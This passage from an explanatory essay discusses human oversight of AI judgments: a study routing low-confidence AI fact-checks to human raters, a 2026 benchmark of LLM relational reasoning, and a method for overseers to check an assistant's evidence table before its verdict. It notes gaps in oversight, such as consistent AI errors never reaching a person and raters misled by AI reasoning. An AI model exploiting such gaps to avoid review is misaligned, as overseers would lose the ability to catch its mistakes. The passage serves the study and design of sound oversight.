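Jain and colleagues got better results by using human judgments only where their AI checker was unsure. They ran the checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of human raters. The human majority was right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so the change raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They chose the cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be slightly smaller.

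They also tried nine ways of helping the human raters with those sentences. Showing the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other help produced a significant gain. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when raters were shown only the evidence and there were enough of them for a majority vote.

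In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy. An aid that helped new raters in a test may therefore need retesting a few months later.

This help supplied knowledge the raters lacked. A rater who reads the right quotation can usually see whether it supports the sentence. If the AI is unsure because five considerations interact, passing the case to people may not help, since they are likely to find it hard for the same reason. And if the AI makes the same mistake in nearly every run, its confidence will be high and the case will never reach a person.

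### Whether a model can check the interactions

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives some reason for caution about handing the interactions to an AI assistant, even though an assistant doesn't share the limits of human working memory. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025, on generated problems of increasing relational complexity.

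In one task, the models received DNA sequences and a family tree for 50 organisms. They had to list the organisms that shared a stretch of DNA without having inherited it from a recent common ancestor. Average accuracy fell from 35% when there were four organisms to find to 1% when there were 25, although the total stayed at 50. The number of organisms to find explained more of the variation in accuracy than the length of the prompt or any other feature the researchers measured.

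The scoring could explain that fall, however, because an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. A model that gets all four organisms right 35% of the time would get all 25 right about 0.1% of the time, even if it were just as accurate on each organism in the longer list. A solver might also work through the organisms a few at a time, so the 25 organisms are not comparable with people's limit of about four variables.

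Another task is much closer to the graphs about cakes. GPT-5.2 saw measurements of a protein for every combination of several mutations and chose the sentence that best described how the mutations interacted. The table shows its accuracy on the three sets of measurements that covered all the levels.

| Interacting mutations | Measurements shown | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 81–83% | 33% |
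| 3 | 8 | 28–35% | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 40–47% | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 13–16% | 25% |
| 6 | 64 | 7–12% | 25% |

The number of measurements doubles at each level, so some of the decline may come from having more to read. The scores also rise between three and four mutations, which suggests that the wording of the options matters. Even so, GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing with five or six mutations, so it was favouring particular wrong answers.

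The usual remedies helped only a little. On the task with organisms, instructions to work step by step raised accuracy from 45% to 65% when there were four organisms to find but made no difference when there were 25. Taking the majority answer from five runs of GPT-5.2 mostly made results worse, though this test used only 15 questions at each level. The models' mistakes followed patterns, such as Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to leave organisms out and GPT-5.2's tendency to favour those with higher numbers. Voting is no better at removing such patterned errors among AI models than among people.

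These figures are about a year old, and AI has improved greatly since, as the machine-checked proofs described earlier show. The paper includes one newer model, GPT-5.4, on two chemistry tasks. On one of them, it found only 9% of the requested molecules, even with chemistry software. No results for later models appear to have been published. The percentages are probably too low for current systems. A designer who wants to rely on a current system should test it on the same planted errors as the human judges.

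A model can also find an interaction by calculation. For three factors, a program adds the results for the patients with one problem and the patient with all three, then subtracts the results for the patients with two problems and the patient with none. For the safe doses, this gives 80 + 70 + 90 + 10 − 50 − 70 − 50 − 100 = −20, the further 20 mg reduction that an overseer reasoning from pairs would miss. The same method works for any number of factors, provided the table is complete and correct.

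So an overseer could ask the assistant for the table, a source for each row and a short program that combines the rows, and not look at the assistant's verdict or confidence until they have checked the rows. Each row is a separate question about one kind of patient, so a panel can divide the rows among its members without separating facts that interact. The assistant may still have left out a factor, such as the patient's age, and checking the rows won't reveal that. Panel members should therefore each write down the factors they expect to find in the table before they see it.
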